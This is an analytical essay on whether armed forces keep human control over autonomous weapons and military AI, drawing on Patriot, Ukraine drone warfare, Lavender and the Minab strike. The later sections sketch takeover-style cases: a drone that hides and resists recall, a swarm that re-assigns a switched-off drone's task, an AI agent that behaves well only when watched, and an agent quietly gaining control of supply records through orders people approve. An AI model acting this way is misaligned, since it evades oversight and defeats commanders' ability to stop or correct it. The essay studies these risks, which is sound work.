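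The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The National Interest's *Fact* adds that commanders prohibited the fully automatic modes. According to Hawley, the permission rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile could land before permission arrived. Patriot had already intercepted nine Iraqi missiles, but commanders were apparently willing to lose much of that protection in the middle of a war to avoid hitting more of their own aircraft.

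This is the best evidence that armed forces will restrain a weapon because they cannot control it well enough. But the restraint turned out to do little harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept and its jets never attacked. The Defense Science Board warned afterwards that future wars would probably be harder. The services' interests may also have played a part. According to Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quoted by We Are The Mighty, many allied pilots considered Patriot more dangerous to them than Iraq's surface-to-air missiles. The service that took away the Army's authority to fire had pilots at risk, and it still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

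The Army later accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question how the system had classified a target. But it did not lengthen training much, and crews continued to make similar mistakes in tests of new software. The Army also kept the automatic mode, which Hawley thinks is necessary against a mass missile attack. For years a rule had required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in Hawley's experience officials often thought someone sitting at the console was enough.

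Friendly fire is still a concern. In 2026 it brought down a jet in Kuwait without killing anyone. The cause was unclear, but New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* connected the incident to the debate over autonomous weapons.

### Avoiding unintended escalation

Governments usually want to limit the wars they fight, and they need their forces to stop shooting after a ceasefire is agreed. A weapon that failed to respond to a recall order could restart the fighting. Automated weapons could also escalate a clash before anyone had decided to. Petraeus and Flanagan warn that if one side's systems attack at machine speed, the other side's defences may respond just as fast, and the exchange could grow within minutes.

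The standard example of a person interrupting such a sequence is from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought five was too few for a real first strike and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, sees the same reasoning behind a 2024 joint statement by the US and China that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons.

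However, a country might give up some control on purpose. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Cold War strategists recognised one possible reason: an enemy can dismiss a threat as a bluff if a frightened leader could still call off retaliation, but not if retaliation is automatic. Samsung built an armed sentry robot for South Korea's border with the North, and says that a person must approve its shots. Scharre suggests that South Korea might nonetheless accept the risks of a fully autonomous gun if it helped to deter an invasion.

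### Legal responsibility

CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) reports that in 2019 the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force. That responsibility can fall on individual officers. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the interception after the missiles launched. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An officer who expects to be blamed for a machine's mistake has good reason to want a way to stop the machine.

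In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes taking the blame for an order that went wrong. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so Ramos gave permission to fire. The shots hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told the commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

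Ramos concludes that people should keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and that AI that flagged contradictory information might have helped him in 2009. His story supports the case for accountability better than the case for human judgment, since an experienced leader with excellent information still made the wrong decision. His objection to autonomous weapons would apply even to a perfectly obedient one, because he thinks they lack judgment.

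Unclear responsibility could weaken this motive. In Just Security's example of a drone swarm hunting scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm broke the laws of war. Officers who thought they would not be held responsible for a machine's choices would have less reason to insist on controlling it. Even officers who expect to be held responsible may accept the risk of using autonomous systems. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* assigns all responsibility for a mission to its commander, but argues that commanders should accept these systems because they will need them to survive and win.

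### Capture and deception by an enemy

An enemy who learns what triggers a weapon to attack can try to provoke it, for instance with decoys. If thousands of drones run the same software, the same trick may work on all of them. Hacking could be worse. Torges notes that nobody today can seize a whole army with a single hack, because the officers and soldiers who carry out orders can, in narrow circumstances, use their own judgment. If AI replaced most of them, an intruder who reached the top of the command network might be able to take control of a decisive share of the force. Torges therefore recommends authenticating orders cryptographically and avoiding any single vulnerability that all the systems share.

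Fear of hacking can also be a reason to leave out an off switch. A radio link that lets a commander stop a weapon might let an enemy stop it too. Authentication reduces that risk, but a force that worries more about hijacking than malfunction might prefer a munition that accepts no orders after launch.

### Weapons that the US retired, cancelled or held back

From 1982 to 1994 the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet ships and attack them without further approval. It never fired one in combat. Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire".

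McGrath's reasons were mostly practical and had little to do with fear that the missile would disobey. It could fly beyond the range of the ship's sensors, so its target might have moved by the time it arrived. It could search the area, but it could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship. Commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but they were unlikely to get permission to fire in a smaller conflict. The missile was also expensive, and McGrath did not want to waste one on an area that might be empty. It had also lost its intended enemy when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

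McGrath most wanted future missiles to have a datalink, so that people could update them on the target's position in flight. The Navy moved in that direction. A later land-attack Tomahawk has a two-way satellite link, and in the manufacturer's video of a newer anti-ship missile, people choose the ship it will attack. Control is valuable here largely because it helps a missile hit the right target. If better sensors let a missile do that alone, the link would be worth less to the Navy. Scharre notes that drones also weaken the objection about cost, because a drone that finds nothing can fly home.

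LOCAAS, an experimental flying munition designed to find and destroy tanks, is weaker evidence. The Pentagon cancelled it during development, and Scharre does not give the reason. Tanks are much harder to find than radars, which reveal their position by transmitting, so the technology may have been inadequate.

Cultural resistance within the services has held back other projects. The Pentagon scrapped a joint programme for a combat drone in 2006, when its budget was booming, and the Navy later abandoned its own plans in favour of a drone that mainly refuels crewed jets. Scharre attributes this to a reluctance to give combat jobs to uncrewed aircraft, even ones that people would supervise. The new Autonomous Warfare Command suggests this reluctance has faded.

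Anduril's Altius drones are a better test, because users who leave the decision to strike to an operator seem to be declining a capability they already have. But the evidence that they do this is a statement by the chief executive of Anduril, which sells the drones. Just Security notes that such restraint often reflects technical weaknesses, including vulnerability to hacking and the risk of hitting the wrong target. Better technology could remove some of these reasons for requiring an operator's approval.

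Buyers of older air defence systems also want autonomous modes that they can choose when to use. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Obama, served with the Army's Hawk missile during the Cold War. The Hawk had an automatic mode that his unit never used, but Kendall told Scharre he could imagine turning it on in an extreme situation. Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system, has four levels of autonomy, and War on the Rocks describes commanders choosing different ones for different threats. A system they could not take out of automatic mode would be useless to these buyers, but their demand for control does not discourage developers from building highly autonomous systems.

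In *Beyond Belief*, an article for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that moral objections should not limit the development of military AI that makes lethal decisions independently. They write that such objections have rarely kept horrible weapons from being developed. But their argument does not answer most of the practical case for control, which includes the fear of shooting down one's own pilots.

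Larry Schuette, then research director at the Office of Naval Research, told Scharre he expected the armed forces to oppose autonomous hunting weapons "until we decide we can't live without them". His precedent was unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. The US Navy insisted for two decades that it would never wage such warfare, then ordered it four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The comparison suggests that a desperate navy might stop requiring human approval for each strike. It is weaker evidence that a navy would give up an off switch, because the Navy loosened the rules on what its submarines could attack but kept command of them.

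### When a weapon seems obedient

All these motives depend on what commanders believe about a weapon. They explain why an armed force would refuse AI that it knew it could not stop, but they give it less reason to refuse AI that appears to obey.

Before 2003, the Patriot missile system appeared to be under control. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as having a human override. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a radar-hunting missile, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. Commanders imposed tight restrictions only after people had died. After the war, the head of the Army's air defence branch asked for a review, worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", as quoted in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

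Patriot also could not hide its mistakes. An AI agent that behaved well whenever people were watching would give commanders less reason to distrust it, and a long record of good service would increase their trust. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, sees a related danger. His interview in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* suggests that the risk lies less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much.

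Errors may be even harder to notice in software that is not a weapon. Commanders would still want an agent that allocates spare parts or drafts battle plans to obey them and resist hacking. But if it began to exceed its instructions, no aircraft would crash, and commanders might have no incident to prompt a check.

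## Does combat push armed forces to give up human approval?

Commanders want weapons they can stop, but a weapon that needs a person's approval cannot act if the approval never reaches it. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the link to the operator, some attacks arrive too fast for people to judge, and there are often more drones than people to fly them.

Both sides have responded by moving parts of the operator's job onto the drone. Usually a person still chooses the target and software only steers the last stretch of flight. Russia has probably gone further and used drones that pick their own targets, some with no radio for calling them off. Armed forces that use such drones give up control over individual strikes, but the drones have little in common with the agents in takeover scenarios.

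### Jamming

Many of the war's small attack drones are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The video and steering commands travel by radio, and jammers drown out both with noise. Jammers are often near the target, so the video tends to break up in the last few hundred metres, when accurate steering matters most.

Onboard guidance gets around this. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a vehicle on the screen and locks onto it. A small computer then follows the vehicle in the camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if the link is lost.

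CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that such guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so Ukrainian forces could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are rough and draw on interviews with officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in favorable results. Ukrainian forces also accepted a hit within a "reasonable radius", and some of the gain came from replacing unskilled pilots rather than from defeating jammers. But an army would find it hard to reject even a much smaller improvement.

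In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, out of nearly two million built that year. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Russia has made a basic version of AI guidance standard on the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one Molniya model in September 2025. The Molniya's software tracks a moving shape that stands out from its background but does not identify it.

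An operator who locks a drone onto a vehicle has approved the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. But once the link fails, nobody can call the drone off, even if the vehicle's crew surrenders five seconds later.

Armies can also counter jamming while keeping the operator in charge. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect, but the cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosives and limits how long the drone can fly. National Security Journal cites an assessment that both sides struggled with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025, and so turned to fibre-optic ones. It also quotes someone who, because of the cost, would rather have three standard drones than one with AI on board.

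### Speed

Speed matters most in defence. A drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers about 1.4 kilometres in the ten seconds an operator might take to check a radar track. That delay may be acceptable with one drone, but with twenty, the last ones could arrive before the operator has looked at them.

Russia is making this problem worse for Ukraine. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia attacked with 96 strike drones on 28 August 2026, about 70% of them jet-powered. A month later Ukraine was stopping 55% of jet drones, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russian documents showed plans to spend heavily on more of them. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) puts the sum at $12 billion. Slow interceptors or too few radars would also let drones through, so the 55% figure does not show that human approval is the bottleneck.

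Armed forces gave up human approval for some defensive weapons, such as Patriot, long before this war. An attacker has less reason to hurry, because it usually chooses when to strike, and a fixed target such as a fuel depot will still be there after a short delay for approval. That could change if attacking drones have to coordinate with each other under fire. Experts told the Associated Press that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

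### Numbers

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Zelensky wants Ukraine to send 1,000 long-range drones a day into Russia, up from just over 300. Ukraine is also short of soldiers. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit in which one operator runs a raid by five bomber drones.

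Flying a drone takes much more of a person's time than approving its strike. A pilot who steers by video is busy with one drone for the whole flight, while an operator whose drones fly themselves is needed only when one of them finds a target. If each decision took 20 seconds, six people could approve 1,000 strikes in an hour, as long as the links worked and requests came in evenly. Automating flight can therefore help an army keep human approval of strikes. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, so operators do not need to be experienced pilots.

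People can also make the decisions in large unmanned attacks. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, and people controlled the robots remotely. Large numbers make human approval much harder to maintain when many drones reach their targets at the same moment, or when jamming leaves only brief chances to communicate. Forces that plan to use very large numbers of drones, such as the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command, may face both problems.

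### How firmly established are the claims of full autonomy?

There is plenty of evidence that software has helped drones reach their targets, but much less that it has chosen the targets. Reports about AI drones often don't clearly distinguish between these two claims.

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched drones from trucks near Russian airbases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) assessed that they destroyed 12 aircraft. The security service said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and detonated at a "specifically designated target". Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the aircraft. According to Just Security, the drones could identify and prioritise targets themselves, but operators selected the final target groups. AI seems to have been a backup for when the signal was lost, after people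 had decided what to attack.

Russia's V2U is a stronger candidate. When Ukrainian military intelligence described it in June 2025, Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) added the caveat "if these reports are true". CSIS's 2026 study concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile network modems. Those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication, but they had a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer designed for robots, and reportedly ran a common program for recognising objects in images.

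The missing modem is good evidence that nobody approved these drones' strikes in flight. It doesn't show that the drones chose their own targets, since a missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio. The recognition software makes independent targeting likely, but the public evidence doesn't confirm it.

CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous behavior. But an operator may have redirected the group, since V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems, and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* suggests that a person could pilot them.

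The best-documented deadly case is from 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. Ukrainian experts who read the drone's unencrypted code said it listed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to that petrol station, where its software was supposed to find a propane tank, but the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

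Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Nvidia confirmed that its computer appears in reporters' photographs, but those photographs show the inside of two other drones. The drone might also count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, if the propane tanks at one petrol station were a "specific target group" that an operator had selected. Requiring human approval might not have saved anyone, since people had already chosen to attack a petrol station and the drone missed because it flew badly.

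Ukraine has also tested autonomous attacks. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described a single test in which quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a mode that attacked any target in a set area. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. According to Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, the test took place two years before it became public. The account comes from a manufacturer, which inferred the cause of death from what the piloted drones found. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. Fedorov has since said that Ukraine is testing AI that selects targets in Crimea, but no deaths from these tests have been reported.

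Some claims rest on much weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relies on a Ukrainian general's description for its claim that one upgraded Russian drone picks the most valuable target. Russia also struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance (Kryzhanivska, 5 December 2026), but "guidance" can mean navigating without satellites to a target chosen in advance.

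In August 2026, Meduza reported that both sides still used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. But CSIS, which had found no full autonomy on the battlefield in March 2025, thought a year later that Russia had probably fielded it.

### When does approval pay?

A calculation with invented numbers shows why an army might drop approval. Suppose it launches 100 munitions. Each strike gains 1 point, and a wrongful strike also loses 10. Without supervision, 5 of the 100 strikes would be wrongful. A person who had to approve each strike would stop 4 of those 5. A munition scores nothing if the person vetoes its strike or the link between them is down.

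Without approval, the army gains 100 points and loses 50 for the wrongful strikes, which leaves 50. With approval and a perfect link, the person vetoes 4 strikes and 96 go ahead, 1 of them wrongful. That gives 96 minus 10, or 86 points. If the link works only half the time, the army gets half of that, 43 points, which is less than it gets without approval. Approval gives the higher score only if the link works more than about 58% of the time (50 divided by 86).

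Now suppose better software cuts wrongful strikes to 1 in 100.

| Wrongful strikes without approval | Points without approval | Points with approval and a perfect link | Link must work more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 86 | about 58% of the time |
| 1% | 90 | about 97 | about 93% of the time |

Jamming makes the link to the human operator less reliable, and better AI raises how reliable that link must be for approval to be worthwhile. Both therefore favour dropping approval. Faster and larger-scale combat has the same effect as jamming, because an answer that arrives too late is no more useful than one that never arrives.

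The result depends heavily on how much weight the army gives to a wrongful strike. If that weight were 20 points instead of 10, unapproved munitions with a 5% error rate would gain nothing overall, and requiring approval would be better however poor the link was. If it were less than 1 point, approval would not be worthwhile even with a perfect link. Every army has reason to give heavy weight to hitting its own soldiers, but the weight it gives to hitting enemy civilians depends on its values and the consequences it fears. Russia and Ukraine have reportedly tested target-selecting drones in Zaporizhzhia and Crimea, where the attacker has few troops of its own to hit by mistake.

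The calculation also assumes that a person approves each strike at the last moment. If the drone has onboard guidance for the final stretch, the operator can approve the target while the link still works and let the drone finish the attack. This avoids many wrongful strikes without losing the drone to jamming, which may be why both sides have adopted it so widely.

A drone's radio signals can be jammed, and they can also reveal its location. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warned that the new Molniyas may evade conventional drone detectors. A drone that sends no radio signals might therefore be useful even where a radio link would be reliable.

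### What does an army give up?

In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". Such a shift could be disastrous for civilians, but it would not by itself produce AI that tries to take over.

An army that stops requiring human approval can still limit when and where a munition attacks and what type of target it attacks. Such a munition has no goals of its own. Its software compares camera images with learned patterns and steers towards a match. It lacks strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, so it cannot anticipate being switched off. It would also gain nothing by staying on, since it destroys itself when it hits its target.

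The V2U's missing modem is still some evidence against the idea that armed forces insist on an off switch. Russian engineers seem to have removed the only way an operator could have stopped the drone in flight, and Russia kept using it. Commanders could probably accept this because the risk is limited. CSIS estimates that the electric version flies about 40 to 60 kilometres, so a malfunctioning drone will soon crash or run out of power. Commanders would have much less reason to accept a system that could keep operating for months with no way to stop it.

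The economics of the war also favour small, narrow AI. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so they can run on cheap chips. Some Russian systems use a hobbyist's computer that costs about $100, and the first Molniya drones reportedly cost around $300 each. Nobody needs an expendable drone to make long-term plans, and for now that capability would cost far more than the drone. Cheaper computing will make it more affordable, but drones still won't need it as long as their missions last only an hour.

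### Long missions and swarms that replan

The pressure to remove people from decisions becomes more worrying when a mission is too long or complicated to specify in advance. An underwater drone, for example, might have to watch an enemy harbour for a month without using its radio. It would need to decide when to move, when to save power and what to do if a fishing boat came close. Its designers would have to give it an objective and let it choose subgoals, such as avoiding capture.

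Armed forces would also want the drone to ignore fake recall orders from the enemy. The drone would then hide, protect itself and resist unexpected commands. Each of these features has a sound military purpose, but together they resemble the behaviour that takeover scenarios warn about. If training made the drone too resistant to commands, it might reject a genuine recall. Authentication codes would help, and so would a timer, set by the commander before launch, that ended the drone's mission regardless of its software's output.

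A program that only plans routes would be unlikely to develop wider aims. A general-purpose model would handle surprises better, but it might bring tendencies from its training that the navy had never asked for. CSIS reports that Russia already adapts general-purpose models with openly available weights for military use, though it does not describe them running such missions.

In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented a design for a swarm of up to ten drones that would share data and take over one another's tasks. CSIS found no confirmed use of it, and swarming in Ukraine was still limited to small experiments in March 2025. V2Us reportedly take evasive action and regroup when air defences destroy one of them, but it is uncertain how they coordinate.

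A swarm that replans could resist shutdown even if none of its drones had a concept of shutdown. Suppose an operator switches off one drone because it is heading for the wrong building. The others detect only that it has stopped responding, as they would if a missile had hit it, so one of them takes over its task and flies to the same building. To prevent this, the operator would have to order the whole swarm to cancel the task, and jamming could block that order too.

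## Does a person who approves an AI recommendation still control the outcome?

Approving an AI recommendation gives a person control only if they could recognise a bad one and would refuse it. The rules would count a trained officer with a working communications link as a human in the loop, but that officer may fail to do either if they have 20 seconds to decide, cannot see the underlying evidence and have watched the software be right all week.

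Reports from Gaza and Iran suggest that approval has sometimes been close to a formality, though much of the evidence is secret. Experiments are more encouraging, because people often ignore a machine's advice and cadets follow bad advice less often than civilians do. In scenarios where AI takes over, dependence is the greater worry, because people have little reason to stop a system they rely on and no longer check.

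### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and is wrong about 100 of them. At half an hour per target, one analyst would need 500 hours to check the list. At 20 seconds per target, the job takes less than six hours, but the analyst will catch only mistakes obvious at a glance. Commanders could assign more analysts, but they often buy such software to reduce the number they need.

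Extra time is of little use to an analyst who sees only a name and a score, without the intercepts and photographs behind them. Adding software-generated explanations may not solve this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research suggesting that simplistic or mentally taxing explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer more readily than its reliability justifies. People may act on bad advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more of these errors when software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has found nothing wrong in 200 checks has a fair reason to hurry through the next one, so more reliable AI can make its supervisors worse at catching the errors that remain.

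Weak review also undermines the military case for having a reviewer. In the earlier hypothetical, an army's 100 unsupervised munitions would make 5 wrongful strikes. The army gains 1 point for each strike and loses 10 for each wrongful one, so it scores 50. If a careful reviewer stops 4 of the 5 wrongful strikes, requiring approval is worthwhile when the radio link works more than about 58% of the time. If a hurried reviewer stops only 1, then 99 strikes go ahead and 4 are wrongful, which gives 59 points when the link works. The link would then have to work more than about 85% of the time to justify requiring approval.

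### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants were members of the public, not military decision-makers. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Kahn argue that this matters little, because fairly junior personnel would do this kind of task and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public.

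Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, and practised on five. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten more, with some features hidden. After most answers, they received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, described either as thoroughly tested and trained or as still in testing. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

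Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those with some background, and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to produce the most trust in it, but the differences are modest. Switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was often correct.

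In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. Both groups failed to take correct advice in about 45% of trials, so they ignored good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice.

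The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but the study cannot prove it. They were better at the task from the start, classifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians classified 52% correctly, barely better than chance. The adjusted estimates do take these practice scores into account, though.

Both experiments also asked people for their own answer before showing them any advice. An officer who opens a target list compiled by software has no first answer to defend, and may be more inclined to accept the software's choices. A survey that took cadets about 12 minutes also can't reproduce weeks of night shifts.

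Distrusting a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published an investigation of Lavender, software that Israel's army used in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Longreads (2024), which quotes the investigation, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man.

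Another officer described constant pressure to supply more targets, according to Ynetnews. It also reports that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after random sampling put its accuracy at 90%. Checking a target's sex would catch few of the errors in the other 10%. It would miss a man who had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited a phone number, two kinds of error mentioned in an opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). An officer identified as B. recalled doing checks "at first", according to Common Dreams. Those words suggest that review became less thorough as the work went on.

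The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejects this account. In a reply to *The Guardian*, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures call for a separate assessment of expected civilian harm.

The reply mostly describes the rules, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be true. In that case, the rules still required human judgment, but officers had stopped exercising much of it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that Israel's use of AI favoured speed over accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems.

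Kahn and colleagues think reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Drawing on later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. On that account, whoever set the confidence threshold had considerable control over the outcome. An officer reviewing one name could do little to change how many mistaken names the threshold let through.

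### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage, radar data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that it gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Before the war, an Army corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many of the people it replaced would have done routine work, but some might also have noticed mistakes.

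On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Senator Tim Kaine puts the deaths at more than 150, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to KEYT. The Pentagon's initial investigation indicated that the US military was responsible, according to sources cited in a *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

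The best-established cause is an outdated record. The building had once been part of a military base, but Just Security reports that a fence separated the two by 2016 and recent satellite images showed signs of a school. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, reportedly used that label without checking it against current images. A July letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cites reports that an analyst had questioned the record as early as 2019.

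The targeting software apparently had alerts reminding users to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, haste explains this part of the failure better than automation bias does, because people overrode a machine's warning. But the school was on a list selected in advance, so the shortage of time was at least partly the commanders' choice.

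The role of AI is less certain. Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026). Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site. It cited officials who listed overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside old imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, summarises Bloomberg's findings. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, blamed a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards" in an interview with The Intercept (2026).

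These explanations are compatible. Software could have recommended a target from a bad record, and people could have approved it without doing the checks their own standards required. Petraeus, the retired general, believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry as of late October. If he is right, the strike met the usual demand for a human in the loop.

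The Pentagon had also removed people whose job was to look for such mistakes. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that a 2022 programme called for mapping in detail where civilians were before an attack, but the administration ended it in 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one.

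Witnesses at a congressional hearing on these problems in Washington on 16 September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The notice from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which held the hearing, lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the commission did not hear a response to the warning from the people who run the system.

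### Agents that draft plans and orders

Some military software already suggests courses of action, routes forces and allocates supplies. It is not a weapon, and a person may approve everything it produces, but a plan is harder to check than a target. An analyst can compare a supposed missile launcher with a recent photograph, while a plan for moving a brigade contains hundreds of choices that depend on one another. The officer approving it sees the agent's chosen plan and perhaps two alternatives, but not the ones it discarded. If fuel later runs short, it may be hard to tell whether the plan, the weather or the enemy was the cause.

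Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that unexpected behaviour by agents inside battle management systems, which help commanders direct forces, could corrupt the agents' pursuit of their goals and lead to unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting. An officer who receives an agent's recommendation might see only that it was presented with confidence, and not the fault behind it.

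Suppose an agent drafts a 60-page order for a brigade's move. One annex gives the agent permission to change records at fuel depots, so it can redirect convoys without waiting for a clerk. The request is reasonable, and a tired officer signs. After fifty such orders, the agent might control much of the supply network without having broken into anything, and the audit trail would show that a person approved every step.

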